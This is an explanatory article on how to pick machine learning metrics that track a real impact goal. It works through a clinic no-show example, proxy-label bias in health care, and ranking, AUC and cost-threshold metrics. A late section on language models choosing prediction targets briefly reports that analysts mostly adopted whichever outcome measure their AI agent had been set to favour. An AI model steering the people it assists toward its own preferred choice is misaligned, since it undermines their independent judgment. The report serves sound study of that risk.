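# Choosing metrics for a machine learning model with a set impact goal, and why good scores may not bring the intended outcome

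## Impact goals, model metrics and the steps between them

A machine learning model is a computer program that uses patterns in example data to produce predictions or other outputs. Organisations build models to change something outside the computer. For example, a hospital may want fewer missed appointments, or a software company may want its engineers to finish work sooner. An impact goal states such a change with a number and a date, so that people can later agree on whether it happened. During development, however, engineers mostly judge a model by model metrics, which are numbers computed from its outputs on test cases, such as the share of cases it got right. Choosing metrics means finding ones that improve when the model becomes more useful for the goal.

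The outcome measure is the real-world quantity that shows whether the organisation has reached its impact goal. For the hospital, it might be the number of appointments patients miss in a month. An engineer can compute a model metric from stored records in an afternoon, before anyone has used the model. The outcome measure takes longer because people must first act on the model's outputs. It also changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a train strike or a flu season.

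Google's training material for developers makes the same distinction in different terms. *Measuring success* separates business metrics, such as revenue, from model metrics, and ranks business metrics first because they are the reason for using machine learning. *Framing an ML problem* calls the two kinds success metrics and evaluation metrics. Its example is a weather app whose model predicts rainfall over the next six hours. The evaluation metric would compare predicted with actual rainfall. The success metric is how often users open the "Will it rain?" feature, where a 50 percent increase counts as success and no increase counts as failure. The forecasts could become much more accurate without users opening the feature more often. In a second example, a video app, success means that users spend 20 percent more time on the site. Even this success metric is a proxy, a recorded quantity used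 in place of whether people found the videos useful, which nobody can observe directly.

Teams often need to distinguish more than two levels of goals. The textbook chapter *Setting and Measuring Goals* separates the goals of the organisation, the product, its users and the model, and uses a legal chatbot to show how they can conflict. Law firms license the chatbot to attract clients. A model that answers legal questions better will please the people who ask them, but fewer of those people will then need a lawyer, so the firms paying for the chatbot may be worse off. The team therefore has to decide whose outcome it is measuring before it can say whether the model improved anything.

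### From data to outcome

Five steps link a model to its impact goal: data, prediction, decision, action and outcome. In a clinic that wants fewer missed appointments, the data are booking records, including each patient's age and earlier absences. The prediction is the probability that a patient will miss the next appointment. The decision is whom to phone, the action is the phone call, and the outcome is whether the patient comes. A model metric compares predictions with attendance in the booking records, so it covers only the first two steps.

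In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) trace this gap to the way researchers usually set up the problem. They write X for what an institution knows about a person, D for the decision it makes and Y for the outcome. Typical datasets contain only X and Y, so researchers overlook the decision, even though the institution can affect Y only through D. To address this, the paper borrows the program logic model, a diagram that evaluators of social programmes use to connect resources such as staff and data with activities, and activities with short-term and long-term results. Under this framework, a new predictive model is a change to a programme, to be weighed against other changes that the same money could fund and that might do more.

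The later steps can fail even when a tool's advice is sound. In a pilot that Liu and colleagues describe, researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that recommended a job programme for each unemployed client, and the caseworkers largely ignored it. The steps worked at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial. Advisers in that programme acted on the data, so the gain came from the whole chain and is little evidence of what the prediction achieved by itself.

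Google illustrates a broken chain with an invented case of customer churn, the rate at which customers leave a service. A team wants more revenue. It builds a model that predicts who is about to leave, so that the company can persuade those customers to stay. The model reaches "95% prediction quality", and the team tries it on a small sample of users. Revenue does not rise, and churn goes up. Google offers three possible explanations:

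- The model can foresee a departure only within seven days, too late for an incentive to work.
- Factors outside the training data also drive customers away.
- The model may need a quality of 97% or more to be useful.

Late prediction is the most instructive of these, because a test on stored data would reveal it only if someone had asked how early the company needs to know. None of the three fully explains why churn rose instead of staying level. Either being contacted by the company annoyed some customers into leaving, or something else changed in the same period. The 95% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of customers leave. If 5% do, a rule predicting that everyone will stay is right 95% of the time.

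### The clinic example

For example, a hypothetical clinic has 10,000 appointments a month, and patients miss 1,000 of them. Staff have time to phone 500 patients a month before their appointments. The calls prevent 40% of the misses that would otherwise occur among the patients called. The impact goal is to reduce missed appointments to 900 a month or fewer by a date the managers set at the start.

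*Mixed-methods evaluation of how a predictive model pilot intervention addresses patient non-attendance* describes a similar real set-up at an English hospital trust, where a purchased model sorted patients into low, medium and high risk and staff phoned the high-risk groups first. Flagel (2026), in *Prediction without intervention*, says miss rates in prediction research are commonly 10% to 20%, so a rate of 10% is at the low end.

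The number of misses that the calls prevent is a product of three quantities:

misses prevented = calls made × share of called patients who would have missed × share of those misses that a call prevents

Suppose first that staff call 500 patients picked at random. One in ten, or 50, would have missed, and the calls prevent 40% of those, or 20, leaving 980 misses that month.

Suppose a model ranks the patients by risk and staff phone the top 500, of whom 250 would have missed their appointments. The calls prevent 100 misses, leaving 900, which exactly meets the clinic's goal.

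A perfect model would fill the list with 500 patients who were all going to miss their appointments. The calls would then prevent 200 misses and leave 800. Better prediction cannot take the clinic below 800, because the staff can make only 500 calls and most calls do not prevent a miss. If the managers had set a goal of 750, even a perfect model would not have met it. Google recommends checking for this problem in any project, since a model can have excellent evaluation metrics even when a perfect one would not meet the success criteria. The clinic can check with one line of arithmetic before it trains a model.

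*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) gives the general form of the ceiling. Let α be the share of the population an agency can check and β the share at risk. If prediction is perfect and α is no larger than β, the agency finds a fraction α/β of the people at risk. For the clinic, α is 5% and β is 10%, so it reaches half of the 1,000 likely absentees. Since 40% of the calls succeed, they work for a fifth of the 1,000.

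They also compare predicting better with checking more as ways to find more people. In their mathematical model, when the predictor explains between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and α is no larger than β, a small increase in capacity finds at least as many people as an equal increase in explained variation. Records of several hundred thousand German jobseekers showed a similar pattern. The comparison leaves out costs, which an agency must add, and assumes that checking the wrong person does no harm. In the clinic, preventing 20 more misses would take either 100 extra calls, if those calls found absentees at the same rate, or a model good enough to put 300 absentees, rather than 250, in the list of 500. The extra calls would probably prevent somewhat fewer than 20 misses, since they go to patients further down the ranking. A manager can work out the cost of the calls from wages,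 but the cost of the better model is much harder to know in advance.

### Accuracy, precision and recall

Before anyone makes a call, the clinic has only its records to judge the model by. Engineers train the model on some of these records, the training data, and compute its metrics on others it has not seen, the test data. Google's *Datasets* adds a validation set for checking versions of the model during development, so that the team does not gradually fit its choices to the test data. Engineers keep these sets separate because a model can do well on familiar examples without having learned anything that carries over to new ones. In Google's example, a spam filter scores 99% on both training and test data, but the team then notices that many test emails are copies of training emails.

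A score also needs to be compared with a baseline, which is the simpler rule, older model or current practice that a new model must beat. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a baseline as a way to quantify the minimum performance at which a new model becomes useful. The clinic has two obvious baselines, phoning patients at random and phoning nobody. Beating a baseline on a model metric is only a relative result. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Leaders Should Know About Measuring AI Project Value* says that technical metrics in general compare a model with something like random guessing and don't directly measure its value to the business.

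The model's output is a probability, and the clinic needs a yes or a no. The decision threshold is the predicted probability above which staff phone the patient. People choose it, and Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* warns against defaulting to 0.5 when one kind of error costs more than the other or when one class is rare. The clinic puts its threshold wherever it yields 500 names. Every appointment then falls into one of four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix:

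- A true positive is a patient whom the model flags and who would miss the appointment.
- A false positive is a patient whom the model flags but who would have come anyway.
- A false negative is a patient who misses the appointment without a flag.
- A true negative is a patient who has no flag and comes.

Google defines three common metrics as ratios of these counts. Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model classified correctly, (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), where the letters abbreviate the four cells. Precision is the share of flagged cases that were truly positive, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of truly positive cases that the model flagged, TP / (TP + FN). The table below gives the counts for a month of the clinic's test data, during which staff phoned no patients. The last column shows what would happen if staff phoned the flagged patients.

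| Rule | TP | FP | FN | TN | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Misses after calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% | undefined | 0% | 1,000 |
| Flag 500 at random | 50 | 450 | 950 | 8,550 | 86% | 10% | 5% | 980 |
| The clinic's model | 250 | 250 | 750 | 8,750 | 90% | 50% | 25% | 900 |
| Perfect model, 500 flags | 500 | 0 | 500 | 9,000 | 95% | 100% | 50% | 800 |

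The model that meets the impact goal has an accuracy of 90%, the same as the rule that flags nobody and prevents nothing. Compared with that rule, the model gets 250 more absentees right and 250 more attenders wrong, which cancel out because accuracy weights them equally. They matter very differently to the clinic, because a wrong flag wastes one phone call, while a correct flag gives a 40% chance of saving an appointment. Random calling prevents 20 misses but has a lower accuracy than calling nobody. In a more extreme example from Google, only 1% of cases are positive, and a model that always predicts the negative class scores 99% "despite being useless".

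Precision is more useful to the clinic because it is one of the three factors in the product above. With 500 calls and a 40% success rate, preventing 100 misses requires a precision of 50%, which the clinic could adopt as a pass mark, the value it agrees beforehand to count as success. This pass mark applies only to precision measured in months without calls. Once staff start phoning, 100 of the 250 likely absentees turn up. The calls' success would therefore lower precision recomputed from live attendance to 30% (150 misses among 500 flags), making the model look worse.

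Tests on stored appointments cannot supply the 40% figure, which is a defensible guess. Flagel cites a review in which three trials of phone calls to patients selected by a model had a median relative risk of 0.61, meaning that misses fell by 39%. But the fall was only about 22% in an American primary care trial that Flagel also lists, where 22.8% of patients in the call group missed their visits, compared with 29.2% of the others. At that rate, the clinic's model would prevent 55 misses instead of 100, well short of the goal, even though its confusion matrix would be the same.

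*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) reports that a hospital in Zurich did not reduce missed magnetic resonance scans by phoning the patients a model flagged as high-risk. On held-out records, 38% of the ten riskiest patients each week missed their scans, against 17% of patients picked at random. Staff then phoned 274 high-risk patients and did not phone 460 others. Of the patients they phoned, 21.9% missed their appointment, compared with 22.0% of the others. The 22.0% is also the precision of the flags in live use. It is much lower than 38%, partly because the study flagged more than ten patients a week and partly because the mix of appointments had changed since the training data. The phone calls were also a weak intervention, because 42% of the patients phoned didn't answer and staff didn't try them again.

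## Turning an impact goal into something a model can predict

The clinic's managers want no more than 900 missed appointments a month, but an engineer cannot train a model directly on that goal. Training needs a target variable, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. To choose one, a team starts from the goal. It settles whose goal the model serves, writes down what would count as success and failure, and defines how it will measure them. It then picks a target variable that suits the decision. Liu and colleagues warn against starting from the data, which means training models on whichever outcomes are available and carrying on if one reaches high accuracy. A model built this way is liable to suit its setting badly.

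### Goals, success and failure

The clinic, as an organisation, wants fewer missed appointments. The product is a daily call list for reaching likely absentees while they can still change their plans. Staff want a short list of people who will pick up the phone, and patients want their appointments without needless calls. The model's goal is only to predict who will miss their appointments.

These goals can conflict. When the legal chatbot answers questions very well, fewer people need a lawyer. *Setting and Measuring Goals* suggests that a model that is just good enough may be the right choice, since it can answer simple questions and pass harder ones to an attorney, which is what the law firms are paying for. The clinic's goals conflict too, because managers could cut misses to 900 by refusing bookings from unreliable patients, who would then go without care.

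In Google's *Try It Yourself*, a worksheet for new projects, teams write conditions for both success and failure and leave out model metrics such as precision and recall. According to the worksheet, a project can also fail in ways other than missing its success condition. The clinic could write that it succeeds if patients miss 900 or fewer of 10,000 appointments in a month. It fails if they miss 980 or more, which phoning people at random would achieve, or if fewer than the present 9,000 patients a month attend. The attendance condition prevents the clinic from succeeding by refusing bookings. The limits on misses are set per 10,000 appointments because a busier month with 11,000 appointments and the same 9% miss rate would have 990 misses.

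In another worksheet exercise, the team describes what it would do if it had to deliver the product tomorrow without machine learning. The clinic could phone people who missed their previous appointment, which is probably a harder baseline to beat than random calls.

Each condition needs a measure that two people would compute in the same way. *Setting and Measuring Goals* divides the definition into the measure itself, how the data is collected and how the result is calculated. To measure how satisfied the law firms using the chatbot are, the company could email a survey to a random 5% of attorneys each month and average their star ratings. To test whether a definition is precise enough, the chapter suggests imagining a developer who must prove to a judge that they met the goal, while an independent party repeats the measurement.

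The clinic's measure is missed appointments per month. Receptionists mark each booking as attended or missed, and the clinic counts the misses in each calendar month. This would not yet satisfy the judge, because one receptionist may mark a patient who arrives 20 minutes late as attended, while another sends the patient home and marks a miss. If such differences are random, they mostly average out. A systematic error is worse because it repeats in the same way every time, so nobody notices it from scatter in the data. For example, if the booking software recorded a miss whenever a receptionist forgot to mark a patient, the monthly count would be too high, and a model trained on the same records would partly learn to predict which receptionists are forgetful.

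A team using the goal-question-metric method states its goal, lists the questions that would show whether it is reaching that goal, and picks measures to answer them. The clinic, for example, should ask how many patients answer the phone, because 42% of those phoned by the Zurich hospital did not. Starting from the goal also helps the team avoid the streetlight effect, the temptation to measure whatever is easy to count. The chatbot company could easily count messages as a sign of satisfaction, but a long conversation may only mean that the chatbot keeps misunderstanding the user.

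### Choosing the target variable

The clinic is lucky, because its records contain almost exactly the event that it wants to prevent. Google's video app is in a more awkward position, since its data do not show which videos people found useful. The team therefore needs a proxy label, "label" being another word for the target variable. Google lists six candidates, all of them flawed:

| Proxy label | Problem |
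|---|---|
| The user clicks "like" | Most users never do |
| The video is popular | Some users may not like popular videos |
| The user shares the video | Some users never share, and some share videos they dislike |
| The user clicks play | Favours clickbait |
| Time spent watching | Favours long videos |
| Number of times the user rewatches | Favours the kinds of video that people rewatch |

Google advises picking the proxy with the fewest problems for the purpose at hand. Checking whether the target variable and the outcome measure share a flaw also helps. A model trained on watching time could meet the video app's goal of more time on the site by recommending longer videos that people find no more useful, since neither number measures usefulness. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

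A target variable can also be accurate and still fit the decision badly. In another of Google's examples, a company stores videos in a fast, expensive cache if it expects 50 or more views and in a cheap cache if it expects 30 to 50, and doesn't cache the rest. If a video gets 30 views, training penalizes predictions of 28 and 32 equally, but the company would cache the video only if the prediction were 32. If the cut-offs are fixed, Google recommends training the model to predict the category directly. If they change, the model should predict the number of views, and the team can set the cut-offs separately. The clinic's cut-off changes with the number of staff available to make calls, so predicting a probability suits the clinic better than predicting yes or no.

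### Predicting cost in place of health need

American health care has a well-documented case of a harmful proxy. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that helps health systems choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict a patient's medical costs in the next. Cost was a convenient proxy for health need, since sicker people generally cost more and insurers already hold the data.

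The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, and linked them to medical records and costs. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Both findings hold because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poorer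 access to care, discrimination and lower trust in the health system. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but this did not prevent the bias, which came from the target variable.

To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the next two patients to be swapped were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients above that percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

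They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the target variable. Avoidable costs are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what share of each quantity came from the 3% of patients each model scored highest, and how many of those patients were Black.

| Target variable | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
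| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on the quantity it was trained to predict. A team that scores its models against total costs will therefore prefer the model trained on total costs, and it can't tell from the score that cost was the wrong choice. The doctors' review did not make up for that choice either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar model scores.

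The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then tried a target variable that combined health with cost, and the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Part of that reduction was to be expected, because the number of chronic conditions is closely related to the new target variable. That number is also an imperfect measure of need, because it includes only conditions that a doctor has diagnosed.

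Science for the People's *Racism In, Racism Out* argues that fixes of this kind largely ignore the structural causes of the bias. A new target variable does not improve anyone's access to ordinary care, but it does change who gets a place in the programme, which is the decision the algorithm was meant to inform.

### Targeting by risk or by benefit

Choosing patients by health need assumes that the sickest gain the most from the programme, and even a perfect measure of need would not test that assumption. The clinic similarly assumes that phone calls most help the patients who are most likely to miss their appointments.

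Liu and colleagues set out the alternative in the notation of causal inference. X still stands for what the institution knows about a person, but the outcome Y now has two versions, Y(0) without the intervention and Y(1) with it. E[ · | X] means the average over people with the same X. An institution can rank people by either of two quantities:

- Risk is E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without the intervention.
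- Benefit is E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X], the expected change that the intervention brings about.

For the clinic, Y is 1 if the patient misses the appointment and 0 otherwise. A useful call therefore makes the second quantity negative, and the clinic should look for the patients for whom it is most negative.

Suppose patient A has a 50% risk of missing an appointment because of unpredictable work shifts, and a call would prevent only 10% of such misses. The call lowers A's risk from 50% to 45%, preventing 0.05 misses on average. Patient B has a 20% risk because of forgetfulness, and a call would prevent 60% of such misses. It lowers B's risk from 20% to 8%, preventing 0.12 misses on average. Ranking patients by risk puts A first, although calling B prevents more than twice as many misses on average.

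The difference also makes precision a poor metric for the clinic. Making all 500 calls to people like A would give a precision of 50% and prevent 25 misses. Making them to people like B would give a precision of only 20% but prevent 60 misses. Precision was a good guide as long as every call had the same 40% chance of preventing a miss, because ranking people by risk then gives the same list as ranking them by benefit.

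The two rankings differ more in some settings than in others. Liu and colleagues describe an American scheme that required unemployed people to use re-employment services if a model predicted that they would claim benefits for a long time. The predicted length of the claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. In data from Cook County, Illinois, supervised release before trial reduced missed court dates somewhat more among high-risk defendants, so ranking by risk made more sense there. But the size of the effect differed considerably between racial groups.

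The main argument for using risk is that benefit is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for the same person. The clinic cannot check an estimate of benefit directly against stored records. It would have to phone a random selection of patients for a while and compare them with similar patients it did not phone. Until it has done that, risk is a reasonable starting point. Patient A would still be the better person to call if a call prevented more than 24% of A's misses.

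An institution may also have a moral reason to help the people who are worst off, even if others would gain more from the same help. Liu and colleagues accept this reason as legitimate, but want institutions to state and defend it openly instead of assuming that the people at highest risk also benefit most. The reason is stronger in care management, where risk stands for illness, than in a clinic trying to fill its appointments.

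### Decisions that need only a prediction

For some decisions the effect of the intervention hardly matters. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, argue that economists have neglected these cases, and explain them by comparing a rain dance with an umbrella. Someone who pays for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only the chance of rain, because the umbrella has no effect on the weather. If π is the payoff, X₀ the decision and Y the outcome, then

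dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct value of the decision at a given outcome, such as staying dry when it rains. If the payoffs are known, a prediction of Y is enough to calculate it. The second term is the value of changing the outcome, which requires a causal estimate. The second term is zero for the umbrella because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for the rain dance because its only possible benefit is to bring rain.

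Their real example is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so the surgery is futile for a patient who soon dies of something else. They trained a model on the records of 65,395 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, and tested it on 32,695 others. About 4.2% of all patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, but among the 1% whom the model ranked as riskiest, 43.5% did. In a simulation covering all of Medicare, giving the operations of the riskiest 10% to other eligible patients with lower risk avoided 10,512 futile operations but postponed surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived. Someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable for nearly four people to wait for each futile operation avoided.

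The clinic could use the same model for either kind of decision. Phoning patients is like the rain dance, since its purpose is to change whether they come. Double-booking a slot that will probably be empty is more like the umbrella, because the second booking does not affect whether the first patient comes. Double-booking could reduce idle slots, but the managers' goal is to reduce missed appointments, which it would not do.

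Prediction can also be enough when an intervention works very well for almost everyone who needs it. Liu and colleagues suggest that large cash payments to people at risk of homelessness in Los Angeles may be one example. They argue that an institution needs causal estimates when an intervention's effects are unknown and vary between people.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, are more optimistic about algorithms in public policy. They calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found that each had large benefits at no net public cost. They conclude that such tools deserve more research and careful evaluation, but not necessarily wider use by governments. Targeting by benefit might also have produced a higher return.

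### Leaving the choice to a language model

Analysts now often ask language models to write the code for a predictive model, and some also let them choose the target. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how well language models choose the target when past decisions have affected the recorded outcomes, a problem they call decision dependency.

The clinic would have this problem if staff had already been phoning some patients. If a group had a 50% risk of missing appointments without a call, and phoning all of them prevented 40% of the misses, the records would show a miss rate of 30%. A model trained on those records would rank this group below patients with a 35% risk who had not been phoned, and staff would stop calling the people the calls had helped. The simplest remedy is to train only on patients who received no call. This works if the data include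 everything that influenced both who was phoned and who attended, and if some patients of every type received no call.

Zhang and Coston gave 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic tasks in child welfare, health care and job training. In each task, the right target was the expected outcome without the intervention, E[Y(0) | X]. They used seven versions of the prompt, ranging from a bare description of the task and data to a full statement of the target, the assumption and the procedure. Another language model graded the 9,240 responses by reading the code without running it, and one of the researchers checked samples of its grades. The table shows the share of responses whose code estimated the right target.

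| Prompt | Models | Child welfare | Health care | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | Six earlier | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| No guidance | Five newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Explains in plain words how the intervention affects outcomes | Six earlier | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Explains in plain words how the intervention affects outcomes | Five newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| States target, assumption and procedure | Six earlier | 99% | 100% | 99% |
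| States target, assumption and procedure | Five newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, could clearly apply the method, but often did so only when the prompt described the problem. In 57% of the child-welfare responses they wrote without guidance, they mentioned the problem in the explanation but did not address it in the code, although most of these responses warned the reader. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did better on job training because its data are famous in research on causal inference. The low health care score may matter less than it seems, since only about 0.9% of those records involved patients in the programme, and ignoring so few would probably change the predictions little.

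The study did not test whether language models choose good proxies. Its health care task used synthetic data from Obermeyer and colleagues with cost as the outcome, so a response could count as correct even if it predicted cost instead of need.

Analysts may not catch such mistakes either. Zhang and Coston cite a randomised study by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts selected the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. They recommend that analysts state the target, the past decision and the training records in the prompt. Analysts should then check the code to see which column is the outcome and which records the model trains on.

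## Metrics for yes-or-no decisions and ranked lists

Suppose the clinic's engineers must recommend one of two models that predict its chosen target variable, whether a patient misses an appointment. Model B is the model from the earlier example, which finds 250 absentees among the 500 patients it ranks as riskiest, and Model A is new. The engineers test both on the same 10,000 appointments, from a month in which staff made no calls. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose each model sorts patients into three groups and gives everyone in a group the same probability, equal to the group's actual miss rate.

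| Patients in order of predicted risk | Misses, model A | Miss rate, model A | Misses, model B | Miss rate, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 150 | 30% | 250 | 50% |
| Next 4,500 | 800 | 17.8% | 400 | 8.9% |
| Last 5,000 | 50 | 1% | 350 | 7% |

Model B is better at picking out a small group of likely absentees, while Model A is better at recognising the half of patients who will almost all come. Which model is better for the clinic depends on how many patients it can phone, so a metric that ignores this limit can rank the wrong model higher.

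### Precision and recall at k

When staff can act on only a fixed number of cases, k, the natural metrics look only at the top k cases in the ranking:

precision at k = positives in the top k / k

recall at k = positives in the top k / all positives

These metrics are common in work on search engines. *Evaluation of ranked retrieval results*, a section of a textbook on information retrieval, explains that ordinary precision and recall are computed on unordered sets of documents, and that the top k results of a search can serve as such a set.

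With 500 calls, model A has a precision of 30% and a recall of 15%, while model B has 50% and 25%. Calls prevent 40% of the misses among the people called, so model A would prevent 60 misses and model B would prevent 100. Only model B would meet the goal of 900 misses. For a given k and test set, precision and recall rank models in the same order, because both divide the number of misses among the top k by a constant.

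Which model is better can depend on k, however. If staff phone the patients within each group in random order, both models find 350 absentees in 1,625 calls, and with more calls, model A finds more. If the clinic is about to hire more callers, an engineer who compares the models at k = 500 may choose the wrong one.

The values can also be hard to interpret. At 5,000 calls, even a perfect model would have a precision of only 20%, because there are only 1,000 absentees to find, so model A's 19% is close to the maximum despite looking low. Neither metric accounts for the order within the top k, which matters if staff run out of time halfway down the list. Both also assume that all k cases are worth acting on. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that such metrics make sense only if more than k people would benefit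 from being selected.

### The area under the ROC curve

Engineers often don't know k when they compare models, so they use a metric that covers every possible threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate, FP / (FP + TN), as the threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under this curve, usually written AUC or AUROC, is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. It also equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half:

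AUC = (correctly ordered pairs + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

The clinic's 1,000 absentees and 9,000 attenders make 9,000,000 pairs of one absentee and one attender. Model A ranks each of the 150 absentees in its top group above 8,650 attenders, and each of the 800 in its middle group above 4,950, which makes 5,257,500 correctly ordered pairs. Another 3,260,000 pairs are ties within a group, and each tie counts as half a correct pair. The AUC is therefore (5,257,500 + 1,630,000) / 9,000,000, or about 0.77. Model B has 4,047,500 correct pairs and 3,330,000 ties, so its AUC is about 0.63.

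Model A therefore has a much higher AUC, although it would prevent 40 fewer misses with 500 calls. Most of its correctly ordered pairs involve absentees in the middle group, whom staff would never phone. A model with a higher AUC can do worse in this way only if the two ROC curves cross. If one model's curve were above the other's everywhere, that model would find more absentees at any number of calls. Here, model B's curve is higher at the left end, where staff phone few patients, and model A's is higher further right. Plotting both curves takes a minute and shows whether the engineers can rely on the AUC to choose between the models.

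The AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of dividing every prediction from a prostate cancer model by 10. The AUC stays the same, but a doctor would tell a man with a 40% risk of aggressive cancer that his risk was 4%, and the man would probably decline a biopsy.

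### Deriving a decision threshold from costs

Suppose the clinic hires a call centre and can phone as many patients as it likes, so it can decide about each one separately. A call costs $4, a missed appointment costs $100, and a call still prevents 40% of misses. Phoning a patient who has a probability p of missing the appointment saves 0.4 × p × $100, or $40p, on average. The call is worth making if $40p is at least $4, which means p is at least 10%.

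Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to choose the class with the lowest expected cost. Let C_FP be the cost of flagging a negative case and C_FN the cost of failing to flag a positive one, each compared with making the right decision. For a case with probability p, flagging costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average and not flagging costs p × C_FN. The two are equal at the threshold

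t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

For the clinic, C_FP is $4. C_FN is $36, because phoning a patient who would otherwise be absent saves $40 on average and costs $4. The threshold is 4 / (4 + 36), which is again 10%. An easy mistake is to set C_FN to the full $100, which gives a threshold of 3.8%. A clinic using model B would then phone all 10,000 patients, spending $40,000 to prevent $40,000 worth of missed appointments.

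The rule depends only on the ratio of the two costs. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, part of the documentation for the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example in which classifying a bad credit risk as good costs five times as much as classifying a good one as bad. A lender should then refuse anyone whose probability of being a bad risk is above 1/6, or about 17%.

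A more effective intervention lowers the threshold. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking if a patient's risk of a heart attack is 10% or more, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

At the clinic's threshold of 10%, staff using model A should phone the top two groups, a total of 5,000 patients. Staff using model B should phone only the top 500, because the next group has a miss rate of 8.9%. The table shows the monthly gain from these and other choices.

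| Patients phoned | Misses prevented | Value of those misses | Cost of calls | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, top 500 | 60 | $6,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Model A, top 5,000 | 380 | $38,000 | $20,000 | $18,000 |
| Model B, top 500 | 100 | $10,000 | $2,000 | $8,000 |
| Model B, top 5,000 | 260 | $26,000 | $20,000 | $6,000 |
| Everyone | 400 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |

Model B is worth twice as much as model A when calls are limited to 500, but without that limit, model A is worth more than twice as much as model B.

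Even this conclusion depends on the assumed effect of a call. If calls prevented only 22% of misses, as in the American primary care trial, the threshold would rise to 4/22, or 18.2%, just above the 17.8% miss rate of model A's middle group. The clinic should then phone only 500 patients with either model, gaining $3,500 with model B and $1,300 with model A.

### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected cost adds up both kinds of error, weighted by what they cost:

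expected cost = C_FP × FP/n + C_FN × FN/n

where n is the number of cases. Phoning nobody costs the clinic $3.60 per appointment in missed opportunities. Phoning 500 patients with model B reduces this to $2.80, and phoning 5,000 with model A reduces it to $1.80. Over 10,000 appointments, the reductions are the gains of $8,000 and $18,000 in the table. Expected cost suits any decision made case by case, provided that people can put figures on both errors.

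Doctors and patients may find such figures hard to state, especially when one of the errors is a missed cancer. Net benefit needs only the threshold:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The factor t/(1 − t) is the odds at the threshold, and it equals C_FP / C_FN. In the clinic it is 4/36, or 1/9, so nine wasted calls cancel out one useful call. Vickers and colleagues compare it to an exchange rate that converts false positives into true positives, so that one can be subtracted from the other. A doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one aggressive cancer has in effect chosen a threshold of 10%, without assigning a value to either outcome.

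At a 10% threshold, model A has a net benefit of 0.095 − 0.405/9, or 0.050, and model B has 0.025 − 0.025/9, or 0.022. Using model A is therefore as good as finding 5 absentees per 100 appointments with no wasted calls. Multiplying these net benefits by 10,000 appointments and by $36 gives the same gains as before.

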